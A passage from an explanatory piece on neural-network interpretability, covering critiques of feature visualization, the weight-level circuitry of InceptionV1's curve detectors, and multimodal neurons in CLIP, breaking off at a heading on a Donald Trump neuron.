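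All of these attacks require access to the model. They matter most when an outside auditor examines a network whose developer has something to hide. Nobody tampered with InceptionV1 to disguise its curve detectors, so the attacks give no reason to think those visualizations are wrong. But they show that the method does not guarantee the fourth premise, which needs evidence from the particular network.

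### Optimised images in an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar split in an ordinary InceptionV1. They chose the last layer because each unit there is known to correspond to one class. They made ten visualizations for each of ten classes and compared the activations these caused in every earlier layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. They measured similarity by rank correlation and rescaled it so that 1 is the similarity of two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity of two photographs of different classes.

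The result was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, a visualization for "cat" and a cat photograph activated the network about as differently as a pizza picture and a cat photograph would. Unfamiliar input alone does not seem to explain this, because same-class photographs from two other datasets, one of them made up of objects outside ImageNet's categories, still produced much more similar activations through most of the network.

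Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, but their measurement supports a narrower claim, because the same feature in a different place counts as a mismatch. In the largest layer, they compared 802,816 values, one for each of 64 channels at each of 112 × 112 positions. Photographers tend to centre their subject, while an optimised image often repeats parts of an object all over the frame, so some of the measured dissimilarity may come from layout. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing would show how much.

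The test also covers only output units, whose visualizations depend on the whole network. A neuron in 3b has only a few layers beneath it. An equivalent test would compare which neurons in 3a are excited by optimised and photographed curves. The attribution pictures for 3b:379 suggest that they are the same neurons, but the pictures are a less exact test than a layer-by-layer comparison.

### What a maximum can prove

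The theoretical part of *Don't trust your eyes* assumes that optimization works perfectly. Let f(x) be a unit's activation on image x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The user receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with their activation values, f_max and f_min, and has to predict f(x) for new images. Without using the images, the user can always guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, and be off by at most half the range.

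The main theorem is that no other strategy comes with a better guarantee. For any prediction rule and any neural network unit f, there is another possible unit f′ with exactly the same extreme images and values for which

largest error ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

The proof is simple when the input is a single number. Suppose the visualization gives x = 0.2 as the input with the lowest activation and x = 0.8 as the input with the highest. One function stays at its minimum until 0.5 and then climbs to its maximum at 0.8. Another starts to climb at 0.2, reaches its maximum at 0.5 and stays there. Both fit the visualization, but they differ by the full range at 0.5, so any guess of the activation at that point is wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

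A second theorem shows that the user cannot even be sure whether f(x) is nearer the top or the bottom of its range. Stronger assumptions about f help little. Knowing that it is convex, for example, is not enough. The user can predict f(x) exactly only if f is constant or a straight-line function of one variable. A known, small limit on how fast f can change helps with the easier task of telling which end of the range f(x) is nearer.

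These worst-case results measure the error at the single worst image. They rule out a guarantee, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces units that would mislead a sensible viewer. They say their argument also applies to the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly, so it gives no reason to prefer those photographs to optimised images. For a curve detector, the same optimised curve could come from a neuron that responds almost as well to flatter curves or from one that ignores them. Only experiments with images that activate the neuron less than maximally, such as the drawings of varying radius, can tell the two apart.

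Geirhos and colleagues also tested their theory's prediction that simpler units should be easier to interpret. They measured how sharply the gradient turned during the first steps of optimization for 84 InceptionV1 units that already had human interpretability scores. Units whose gradient turned less had somewhat higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.36). But how far the whole optimization path strayed from a straight line was essentially unrelated to the scores (0.02), so the support for the prediction is weak.

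### What people learn from the images

Two controlled studies tested whether people can use optimised images to predict what a unit does. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants either optimised or natural reference images for a channel of InceptionV1. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's activations, and had to pick the one that strongly activates the channel.

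Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, instead tested whether people could predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly excites a channel and made two versions, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. One square was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible, and the other to reduce it as little as possible. Participants had to say which version excites the channel more. Guessing gives 50% in both tasks.

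| Experiment | Participants | Optimised images | Natural images | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 10 | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Second experiment, nine strongest and nine weakest images | 23 across all conditions | 72% | 91% | not reported here |
| Second experiment, one strongest image | as above | about 65% | 73% | not reported here |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 323 online, across all conditions | 67–68% | 66–67% | 60% |

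In the first study, participants did clearly better with natural images than with feature visualizations, and were about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels hand-picked for being easy to interpret gave much the same results as random ones.

This bears less directly on causality than it may seem. Someone who sees nine clocks and concludes that 3b:379 is a clock detector will correctly pick the clock from the next pair. Knowing what accompanies the feature helps as much as knowing the feature itself. The task also favours natural reference images, because the new images are natural too. Borowski and colleagues reply that such methods are meant to explain behaviour on natural images. That is fair, but it is a different purpose from determining whether a neuron detects curves or clocks.

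The task with covered photographs comes closer to that problem. In it, natural images no longer had an advantage, and optimised images had no clear advantage either. Simple rules that ignore the channel, such as choosing the photograph where the main object is uncovered, were right about 63% of the time. The two first authors, who designed the task, scored only one to six percentage points higher than the online participants.

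The result counts against the general claim that optimised images show what causes a unit to activate, but it applies less well to curve detectors. The squares all had the same size and shape, so they could not cover a curve while leaving the rest of a clock visible. Zimmermann and colleagues also sampled units only from the 3×3 and pooling branches, whereas 3b:379 is in a 5×5 branch. Accuracy varied widely between units, and some units were easy whichever reference images were shown.

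A more recent objection is that tasks of the first type can overstate participants' understanding. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the weakly activating images rule out corn, so a participant can choose correctly without being able to describe what the unit detects. It proposes a control that replaces the strongly activating images with uninformative ones. If the task measures only understanding of the feature, accuracy should then fall to 50%. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions, so the 92% may include some success by elimination.

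### More natural-looking images

Much of the newer work tries to make optimized images easier to read. MACO breaks an image into waves of different frequencies and fixes the strength of each, so that optimization can change only how the waves line up. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualize the neurons behind a network's decision. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce pictures that excite the chosen neurons. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends optimization to features inside image generators, and starts from an image already steered towards the feature.

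More natural images may help with the third premise, since people can recognise what they see. But they can also bring back the problem that optimization was supposed to solve. A generator that draws only plausible scenes might put the curve for 3b:379 on a clock. Geirhos and colleagues give a similar example, in which a unit detects grass but its visualization shows a realistic cow standing on grass. Such an image would pass their similarity test but still mislead people about what the unit detects.

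The available scores don't settle which method is best. *VITAL* (2025), which steers the image towards the internal statistics of real photographs, reports better results than older methods. One of its scores is the gap between a neuron's activation on the synthetic images and on control images, but a meaningless adversarial pattern could also score well. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares MACO with the 2017 method on resemblance to real images and on transfer to other networks, and acknowledges that no single score is enough.

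### Curve detectors and neurons known only from pictures

Cammarata and colleagues had themselves asked whether such extreme images represent a neuron's ordinary behaviour, and for the curve detectors they had other evidence. This included the drawn curves, which contain none of the hidden patterns that optimization can introduce, and the hand-labelled photographs for 3b:379. As a further check, *Curve Circuits* reconstructs the detection algorithm from the weights. A fooling circuit like the one Geirhos and colleagues built would appear in the weights as connections unrelated to curves. These methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way.

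That reply covers ten neurons out of about 10,000, and the work took months instead of the week the team had planned. *Curve Detectors* nevertheless concludes more broadly that visualizations and dataset examples together are strong evidence of what a neuron does. The team says it understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance.

Using optimised images and top photographs together is better than using either alone for ruling out things that merely appear alongside a feature, as the clocks showed. But both kinds of image come from the upper end of a neuron's range, so both can miss what excites it weakly, such as the dog-like animals that weakly excite ResNet-50's "snow" channel. Zimmermann and colleagues tested five natural and four optimised images together and found no measurable advantage over either kind alone. Their participants spent only seconds on each trial, so this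 doesn't show what a careful researcher could learn, but it is a reason not to trust first impressions. The first impression of the curve detectors was correct, but that one case can't show how many other first impressions would pass the same tests.

If a neuron is known only from its visualization and top images, its label is best treated as a hypothesis. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it. A quick next step is to look at photographs from the middle of the neuron's activation range. Switching the neuron off is less useful for checking the label because, as *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out, it can show that the network relies on the neuron without showing that the label is correct. Testing the label requires images that separate the supposed feature from the things that usually appear with it.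 A neuron that seems to respond to a dog's head or a particular person needs a much more elaborate set of these images than a curve detector does.

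## How curve detectors are computed from the weights

The weights can show how the network gets from pixels to the response of 3b:379, whereas drawings, photographs and optimised images show only which inputs make it fire. A pre-activation is a weighted sum, so anyone who knows what the neurons of 3a respond to can work out from the weights which patterns raise the sum and which lower it. The weights also provide evidence about the neuron's purity, since a second function would need its own connections.

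In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues list seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, and three of them depend on the neurons' connections. First, the weights into the neurons implement a method for detecting curves. Second, later neurons use the output in ways that make sense for a curve signal. Third, a person who understands the method can rebuild the detectors by setting the weights by hand.

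### From edges to curves

The route from pixels to the curve detectors runs through five layers: conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, 3a and 3b.

Many neurons in conv2d0 are Gabor filters, whose weights form a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes. A Gabor filter responds to an edge at one orientation if the edge is at the right offset within the patch and its light and dark sides are the right way round. These filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs, so when one has a pre-activation of g, the other has roughly −g.

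The next layer, conv2d1, has 1×1 windows, so a neuron there can combine only the outputs at a single position. That is enough to make use of a pair:

max(0, g) + max(0, −g) = |g|

The sum is large for a strong edge whichever side is darker. Weights applied directly to the pixels could not do this, because swapping light and dark would turn a strong positive response into a strong negative one. The curve detectors' insensitivity to brightness therefore begins here, two layers before the first proper curves. The real neurons only approximate the formula, since the pairs are not exact opposites and InceptionV1's first-layer filters are messier than those of most vision networks. Neurons in conv2d1 also sum filters with similar orientations, which makes them less sensitive to the exact position of the edge.

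The layer conv2d2 has 3×3 windows, so it can combine edges at neighbouring positions. Edges that lie end to end at the same orientation make a line, and about a quarter of the neurons in this layer detect lines. If the orientation turns slightly from one position to the next, the edges make a tiny curve instead. The layer also contains detectors for concentric arcs, which probably help later curve detectors tolerate a wide range of radii, and detectors for combed edges, which contribute to combing. None of these neurons is very selective. A line detector, for instance, still fires moderately when a small curve runs along its line.

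Neurons in 3a combine the lines and tiny curves into longer curves, but they also have weak echoes on the opposite side, which disappear in 3b. According to Olah and colleagues, the curve detectors in 3b depend mainly on these early curve detectors and on line detectors, with many smaller connections from other neurons.

At each stage, a neuron has positive weights from neurons that detect simpler shapes, at the positions and orientations where those shapes would lie along the larger shape it detects. Neurons at each stage also cover a larger part of the image than those in the stage before, so the shapes they detect can be longer.

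### Two neurons and 25 weights

The connection from one early curve detector in 3a to one detector in 3b is a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When the two neurons have the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. An early detector that fires at any point along this curve raises the later neuron's pre-activation, and the contributions from different points add up.

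Olah and colleagues describe the pattern as a search for a "tangent curve" at each point. Where the top of an arch (∩) touches the bottom of a bowl (∪), both curves are horizontal, so they have the same tangent. A neuron that detects only short horizontal lines responds the same way to both, but an early curve detector distinguishes them because its response also depends on which way the line bends.

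A 3b neuron that detects arches has positive weights from early arch detectors along the curve and negative weights from early bowl detectors along the same curve. Olah and colleagues report that, in every pair they describe, early curves of similar orientation excite the later neuron and early curves of the opposite orientation inhibit it.

In pairs whose orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on one side of the curve than on the other. This is expected because an arch changes direction from its left end to its right end. An early detector tilted slightly to the left fits the left part of the arch better than the right, and has its larger weights there.

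The signs of the weights also explain why photographs of curves at the wrong orientation gave lower pre-activations than photographs with no curve. The weights for opposing curves are negative along the whole arc, so a clear opposing curve lowers the sum more than an empty background does.

### An example with three positions

Neuron 3b:379 has 6,400 weights from 3a, but a made-up neuron with nine is enough to show how the method works. Suppose it detects arches and receives inputs at the left, middle and right of the arc. At each position, one earlier neuron detects small arches, one detects lines along the tangent, and one detects small bowls. The arc is so shallow that a straight line or a bowl through the middle also passes close to the other two positions.

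| Earlier neuron | Weights (left, middle, right) | Activations for an arch | Activations for a straight line | Activations for a bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small arch | +2, +3, +2 | 4, 5, 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Line | +1, +1, +1 | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 5, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Small bowl | −2, −3, −2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 5, 4 |

With a bias of −12, the pre-activations are:

arch: 31 + 6 − 0 − 12 = 25

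straight line: 7 + 13 − 7 − 12 = 1

bowl: 0 + 6 − 31 − 12 = −37

The first number in each sum comes from the small arches (for the arch, 2·4 + 3·5 + 2·4 = 31), the second from the lines and the third from the small bowls. After the ReLU, the neuron's activation is 25 for the arch, 1 for the line and 0 for the bowl.

The arch would still produce a stronger response than the straight line if the numbers were somewhat different, since the weights from the line neurons would have to be more than four times as large for the two responses to be equal. Some response to straight lines is hard to avoid, however, because the neuron detects arches partly through its inputs from line neurons. This supports Cammarata and colleagues' decision not to count weak responses to straight edges as a second function.

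The inhibition matters for busier images. It isn't needed to reject the bowl, which would have a pre-activation of −6 without the negative weights and still leave the neuron silent. But suppose a texture of small ripples fully excites both the arch neurons and the bowl neurons at all three positions, and excites the line neurons to a level of 2. Without inhibition, the later neuron's pre-activation is 25, the same as for a clean arch. With inhibition it is 31 + 6 − 31 − 12 = −6, and the neuron stays silent. The negative weights therefore let it respond to an arch that stands out from its surroundings and ignore a surface that contains bits of every shape.

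### What later neurons do with the curves

If 3b:379 signals a curve at a certain orientation, neurons in 4a should use its output where such curves help identify a shape. Olah and colleagues list circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature among the shapes whose detection relies on the curve detectors.

A circle has an arch at the top, a bowl at the bottom and arcs of other orientations in between, so a neuron can detect one by taking positive weights from each curve detector at the place where its arc would lie. Some neurons in 4a combine the 3b curve detectors this way. Others respond to curves that face away from the middle, a pattern that the Circuits articles call an evolute.

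The network uses much the same arrangement at smaller scales. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows small curves from conv2d2 forming a small circle in 3a, and medium-sized curves from 3a forming an evolute in 3b.

This evidence depends on correct labels for the later neurons, which come from many of the same methods, but not on how an observer labels the photographs that excite 3b:379. Still, a mistaken label for the curve detectors would have to fit the position of each weight into the circle neurons. "Clock detector" fits badly, because nothing would explain why a clock at the top and a clock turned differently at the bottom should make a circle.

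### One template for a family

The ten curve detectors would be much harder to understand if each had its own method. Instead, their weights are approximately rotated copies of one another. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance, and they take the definition from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For the curve detectors, x is the image around one position, and f(x) is the list of the ten neurons' activations there. On the left, g rotates the image. On the right, g moves each activation along the list to the neuron for the new orientation. With ten evenly spaced neurons, one step is 36 degrees. If an image gives the activations 5, 25, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, then rotating it by one step should give 0, 5, 25, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The joint tuning curves test almost exactly this, since they show the activations of all ten neurons as photographs rotate.

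The weights have a corresponding symmetry. If a is an early curve detector, b is a later one, and T turns an orientation by a fixed amount, then

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where the grid of weights on the right is also a turned copy of the grid on the left. The connection depends on the angle between the two neurons and not on the orientation of either.

Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four curve detectors at 90-degree intervals in each of two layers. Every early detector connects to every later one, which makes 16 grids of weights. In a table of these grids, the ones on the diagonal join neurons of the same orientation and are excitatory, while the others are inhibitory. The curve of positive weights turns by 90 degrees from each diagonal grid to the next. If the symmetry were exact, four grids, one for each angle between an early and a later detector, would determine all 16.

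An ordinary convolutional network has a similar symmetry for shifts because its architecture applies the same weights at every position. Nothing in InceptionV1's architecture forces a rotated curve detector to have rotated weights, so training must have produced the resemblance.

The curve detectors are only approximately rotated copies of one another, partly because of the pixel grid. A 5×5 square of weights fits exactly onto itself after a turn of 90 degrees, but not after one of 36 degrees. Training adds further irregularities. One neuron in a family may have slightly different connections or a small exception, and some families lack a member. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that treating a family as equivariant can hide such details. They also chose the four detectors in their illustration for their clean weights and even spacing. Someone who understands one curve detector therefore knows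 the main pattern in the others, but one of the ten could still have a quirk of its own.

To test whether they had understood the families correctly, Olah and colleagues trained a new network on ImageNet, loosely modelled on InceptionV1. They forced half of its neurons to exist in 16 rotated copies and made the other half invariant to rotation. If the families in the ordinary network consist of rotated versions of one feature, the rotated half should contain similar families. In 3b they found counterparts of the curve detectors and of the neurons for object boundaries, parted fur and divots (sharp curves that stick out).

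The network had very poor accuracy because nobody had tuned it, so the features did not require a good classifier. Olah and colleagues count this as a successful prediction, and it is, though a limited one. The result suggests that such a network naturally learns a rotated family of curve detectors. It does not measure how closely the ten neurons in InceptionV1 follow the ideal, since the new network had exact copies by design.

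### Making indirect connections readable

*Visualizing Weights* compares reading a network's weights to reading a compiled computer program whose variable names have been lost. Feature visualizations serve as replacement names. The usual diagram shows the optimised image of each earlier neuron beside its grid of weights, with positive and negative weights in different colours. A table of these grids for two neuron families makes patterns like the diagonal easy to see.

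The labels have to be right for this to work. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and about 80% of those in early vision. Interpreting a connection requires understanding the neurons at both ends. If the neurons the team didn't understand were distributed at random, about 64% of the connections in early vision would be interpretable (0.8 × 0.8).

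Many connections are also indirect, including those from 3a to the curve detectors of 3b. The bottleneck channels in between are often polysemantic, which is a good reason to skip over them with expanded weights. For earlier neuron i and offset (u, v), the expanded weight is

W(u, v, i) = Σ w₂(u, v, k) · w₁(k, i)

where w₁ leads from neuron i to bottleneck channel k, w₂ leads from channel k to the later neuron, and the sum runs over all the channels. In practice the team obtained these products by taking gradients through the network, after removing each nonlinear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one. The same procedure can reach back over several layers.

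Weights expanded across more than one layer can reveal a simpler rule than the direct connections do. Neuron 3b:208 responds to an absence of colour at the centre of its window. Its strongest inputs are five neurons in 3a that detect a boundary between coloured and colourless areas, and the role of each is not obvious. The expanded weights from conv2d2 show that, through their combined effect, colour in the centre reduces the neuron's activation.

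The shortcut can mislead because it ignores the ReLUs. Suppose a bottleneck channel has a weight of +1 from neuron A and −1 from neuron B, and the later neuron has a weight of −2 from the channel. The expanded weight from B is (−1) · (−2) = +2, so B appears to excite the later neuron. If A has an activation of 3 and B of 2, the channel's output is 1, and B has weakened the inhibition from A. But if B is active alone, the channel's pre-activation is −2, which the ReLU turns into zero, so B cannot excite the later neuron by itself.

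A positive expanded weight can mean either direct excitation or relief from inhibition. *Visualizing Weights* suggests ways to distinguish the two, such as calculating the gradient for a particular image or finding the largest effect that one neuron can have on another. For the main curve connections, the attributions and drawn curves agree with the simple reading that a positive weight means excitation, so the pattern is unlikely to come from ignoring the ReLU. There is less evidence of this kind for weaker connections.

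### The small weights

Researchers who read weights usually start with the largest and stop when there are too many left to study. Olah and colleagues report finding no sign of another cause of firing in the curve circuit, but they also say they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

How much those weights matter depends on how they combine. Suppose 25 large weights of 1 come from neurons with an activation of 10, which adds 250 to the pre-activation. Another 6,000 weights have a size of 0.02 and come from neurons with an activation of 1. If their signs are random, they typically change the sum by about 1.5, which is negligible. If they all have the same sign, they change it by 120. Each of these small weights looks unimportant on its own in both cases, so one can't tell the cases apart from a list of the largest weights.

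A feature spread over many neurons could produce a coordinated set of small weights. Gorton applied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of learned features, to the early layers of InceptionV1. She found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features. A small weight from such a neuron may therefore be part of a meaningful connection.

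Other small weights may serve no purpose. When features share neurons, a connection that one feature needs also links unrelated features, and these unwanted links are called interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat them as a central obstacle to using a network's weights to explain its behaviour in general, and not just on one input. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) addresses the same problem and notes that a neuron that contributes to several features does so differently in different contexts. The problem is less severe for the curve circuit's main connections, because the neurons at both ends are comparatively clear, but it remains in the long tail of small weights.

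### The network with hand-set weights

Someone who understands how curve detection works should be able to build a curve detector without training one. *Curve Circuits* reports an attempt to do this, in which Chris Olah based a network's weights on the team's account of the method and Nick Cammarata developed the network further for the article. They called it an "artificial artificial neural network".

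*Zoom In* describes the approach as a clean-room reimplementation, a software engineering term for rebuilding a program from a description of what it does, without copying its code. Here the code would be the learned weights. According to Olah's slides, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, leading up to the curve detectors. The network has around 50,000 parameters, far too many to choose one at a time. The symmetry makes the job manageable because the program can take a rule for how early curves of one orientation form a later curve and apply it at every other orientation.

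The team then compared how the hand-set and learned neurons responded to the same drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations. The hand-set neurons' responses approximated those of the learned neurons across that range.

The result shows that the described method is sufficient to produce this behaviour. A verbal account such as "excitation along the tangent, inhibition from opposing curves" can sound convincing while leaving out something essential. If the account had lacked a necessary step, the network built from it would probably have responded to lines as strongly as to curves, or to curves at the wrong orientation.

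The builders knew what responses they wanted. The clean-room procedure kept them from copying the weights, but they could still have adjusted a rule until the output looked right. This is less of a worry in a network this large than it would be with a handful of neurons, because a few rules, repeated over many orientations, determine most of the weights, and there are few ways to improve one neuron's response without changing the others.

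The hand-set neurons lack the learned neurons' robustness to colour and texture. The basic geometry of lines and curves is enough to reproduce the response to orientation and radius, but a detector for photographs also needs this robustness. Some of the learned weights outside the basic account must therefore help provide it.

The equivariance article describes one such connection, in which many of the early neurons that detect a change from one colour to another feed the line detectors. A colour difference between the areas above and below a horizontal line excites its detector, whatever the two colours are, while a difference between left and right inhibits it. The colours thus help to confirm that the line is a real boundary, without making the detector specific to any hue. Cammarata also studied how the shape neurons take in more sophisticated texture inputs from layer to layer.

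The similar responses to drawn curves also do not prove that InceptionV1 uses the method that the team programmed, because two networks can respond similarly to a set of drawings while using different methods. That conclusion also requires evidence from the weights, where the curves of positive and negative numbers are visible. Together, the weights and the similar responses make a good case that the described method accounts for most of the learned neurons' response to drawn curves.

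They don't show what the rest of the weights do on photographs. Editing the network is one way to find out. In an example from a different circuit in Olah's slides, removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. For 3b:379, one could set every incoming weight that the account doesn't cover to zero and run the neuron on ImageNet again. If it still ranked the photographs in nearly the same order, those weights would matter little for this neuron. If the order changed, the photographs whose rank changed most would show what the account had missed.

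## What the multimodal neurons in CLIP respond to

Most of the evidence about multimodal neurons comes from studying the images that excite or inhibit them. Researchers could draw the shapes that excite curve detectors and trace the detectors' weights back to edges, but neither method works well for multimodal neurons. These neurons are at the end of CLIP's vision side, dozens of layers from the pixels, and respond to subjects such as Spider-Man that no short program can draw in every style.

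Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the original "Spider-Man" neuron, number 244 in RN50x4, by looking through dataset examples. According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, it responds to photographs of spiders and of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to images of the word "spider". By contrast, neuron 483 in InceptionV1, a person detector, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawn faces or written words.

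### What counts as a multimodal neuron

To count as multimodal, a neuron has to respond to its subject in photographs, drawings and written words. It also has to be selective, because a neuron that fired for every drawing and every word would not be responding to a particular subject. Goh and colleagues set no numerical threshold for either condition, so deciding whether a neuron qualifies takes some judgement.

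CLIP's vision side takes only images as input, so the team made images of English words and ran them through the network to find which ones activate a neuron.

Three other terms describe neurons that can look similar:

| Kind of neuron | What makes it fire | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many-faceted | Visually distinct kinds of image, usually with one subject | A grocery store detector that fires for shop fronts and for interiors |
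| Multimodal | One subject in photographs, drawings and images of words | The Spider-Man neuron |
| Polysemantic | Several unrelated subjects | 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which fires for cats and cars |
| Grandmother cell | One person or thing and nothing else | A hypothetical brain cell for one's grandmother |

Multimodal neurons are an extreme case of many-faceted neurons. They differ from polysemantic neurons because their facets are related, though the connection may be cultural rather than visual. Neuron 244, for example, responds to both spiders and a man in a red and blue costume. These look nothing alike, so someone who had never heard of Spider-Man would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

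*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces the idea of the grandmother cell to the 1960s, when Lettvin proposed cells that respond to a familiar person and Konorski proposed similar "gnostic" cells for complex stimuli. CLIP's neurons don't fit the strict version of this idea because they also fire, more weakly, for related things. For example, a Barack Obama neuron fires for Michelle Obama, and a "morning" neuron fires for pictures of breakfast.

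### Neurons for people in the human brain

Research on CLIP's multimodal neurons starts from a comparison with neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the human brain that is important for memory. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded individual cells there while eight epilepsy patients looked at pictures. Surgeons had already implanted electrodes in the patients to find the source of their seizures.

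In a first session, a patient saw about 94 pictures of people, animals, landmarks and objects. A later session included three to eight versions of each person, animal, landmark or object that had produced a response. The electrodes picked up 993 units, each either one neuron or several that the recording could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture.

The researchers then tested whether a unit responded to a person or only to one particular photograph. They calculated the probability that a random picture of the person would excite the unit more than a random picture of something else, which is called the area under the ROC curve. It is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for a unit that responds to both alike. A unit passed if it scored higher for the person than for each of 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Fifty-one units passed, with a median score of 0.94.

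One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the letters of her name. It did not respond to pictures of somebody else as Catwoman. Another responded to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The mistake suggests that the unit's response depended on what the patient took the building to be. A visual similarity between the two buildings could also explain the response to the temple, but not the response to the words.

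Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded selectively to both an individual and that individual's written name. The share was higher in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, where 86 of the 314 units that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching name. That study calls only these 86 units "concept cells". By the same standard, a CLIP neuron that responds to photographs and drawings of a person but not to the person's name would not be a concept cell.

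### A survey of CLIP's last convolutional layer

Goh and colleagues studied the final convolutional layer of the vision side in four CLIP models, and did most of the detailed work on RN50x4. They found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, and similar features in an earlier version that had learned to predict the words of captions instead of matching captions to images. The contrastive objective is therefore probably not essential to producing such neurons.

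RN50x4 has about 2,560 neurons in this layer, too many to study each one closely. For a first look, the team used feature visualizations and the dataset examples and written words that most activated each neuron. They also classified a sample of 50 neurons and judged 38 (76%) interpretable, 9 (18%) polysemantic with interpretable facets, and 3 (6%) uninterpretable so far.

The interpretable share, 76%, has a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in judging the neurons. The 76% also does not measure how many neurons are multimodal, since a neuron that responded only to photographs of dogs would count as interpretable too.

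The team sorted selected neurons into families by hand. The families include:

| Family | Example | What excites the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| People | Jesus Christ | Crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus, his written name |
| Emotions | Surprise | Surprised faces, even mostly hidden ones, and slang such as "OMG!" |
| Regions | Australia | Its place on an unlabelled world map, and words and images connected with it |
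| Fictional universes | *Star Wars* | Characters and concepts from the films |
| Colours | Yellow | The colour, and the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |
| Typography | "-ing" | Strings of letters with similar spelling, in various sizes and rotations |

Other families respond to religions, holidays, brands, art styles, periods of time, and personal traits such as age and gender. Some neurons respond to the number of copies of the same thing in an image. The typographic neurons surprised the team, because the same layer already contains neurons that respond to what words mean. Goh and colleagues suspect the typographic neurons help the network represent words it cannot fully recognize.

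Region neurons respond to place names, buildings, clothing, wildlife, public figures and the faces of a region's most common ethnic group. Counting them is difficult because many other neurons have some connection with a place. An entrepreneurship neuron, for example, responds to California on a map. The team first counted only neurons for which the five words that excited them most were all explicitly geographic, and found 64 in RN50x4, or 2.5%. This missed neurons with less direct connections, such as a Canadian neuron that responds strongly to "hockey". After estimating how many they had missed, the team put the share at about 4%, or as much as 8% under a looser definition.

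Region neurons can also be narrower than their labels suggest. The Europe neuron fires for the names of European cities, but the general United States neuron mostly does not fire for the names of American cities. Those names excite narrower neurons, such as one for the West Coast. The label "United States neuron" therefore describes the neuron's strongest responses but isn't a reliable guide to what else will excite it.

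### Visualizing one facet at a time

Ordinary feature visualization works poorly for many-faceted neurons because the optimised image may mix several facets into something unrecognisable or show only one. Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualization to steer the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, text, logos or buildings.

They first collected images of the theme and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish them from ordinary photographs. The probe uses the activations of an earlier layer and learns a weight for each unit in it. A positive weight means that the unit is a sign of the theme. They then searched for the image x that maximises

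f(g(x)) + Σ wᵢ · gᵢ(x) · ∂f/∂gᵢ

gᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i in the earlier layer, f computes the chosen neuron's activation from that layer, and wᵢ is the probe's weight. The sum runs over all units i. The product gᵢ · ∂f/∂gᵢ is a form of attribution, like the one for curve detectors but with a gradient in place of the weight. The extra term favors images that excite the neuron through units associated with the theme.

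Consider an invented example with three earlier units that detect eyes (e), letters (l) and hair (h). The neuron's activation is f = 2e + 3l, so hair has no effect on it. For the theme of faces, the probe gives eyes and hair a weight of +1 and letters a weight of −1. The objective becomes

(2e + 3l) + (2e − 3l) = 4e

The letters cancel out, and only eyes remain. A simpler method would add the probe's score directly to the neuron's activation:

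(2e + 3l) + (e − l + h) = 3e + 2l + h

This still rewards letters, and also hair, which the neuron doesn't respond to. Letters won't usually cancel exactly in a real network, but Goh and colleagues report that their objective gives much better images than the simpler one. They believe the gradient filters out parts of the earlier layer that don't affect the neuron.

For emotion neurons, the face theme produces faces with different expressions, such as smiling, crying or wide-eyed shock. A face in one of these images is weak evidence that the neuron responds to faces, because the method pushes every image towards a face. The expression is better evidence of what the neuron responds to, since the same theme produces a smile for one neuron and tears for another. The method can't reveal a facet that nobody thought to collect images for. The team also had trouble getting any kind of feature visualization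 to work on the largest CLIP models.

### The Donald Trump neuron

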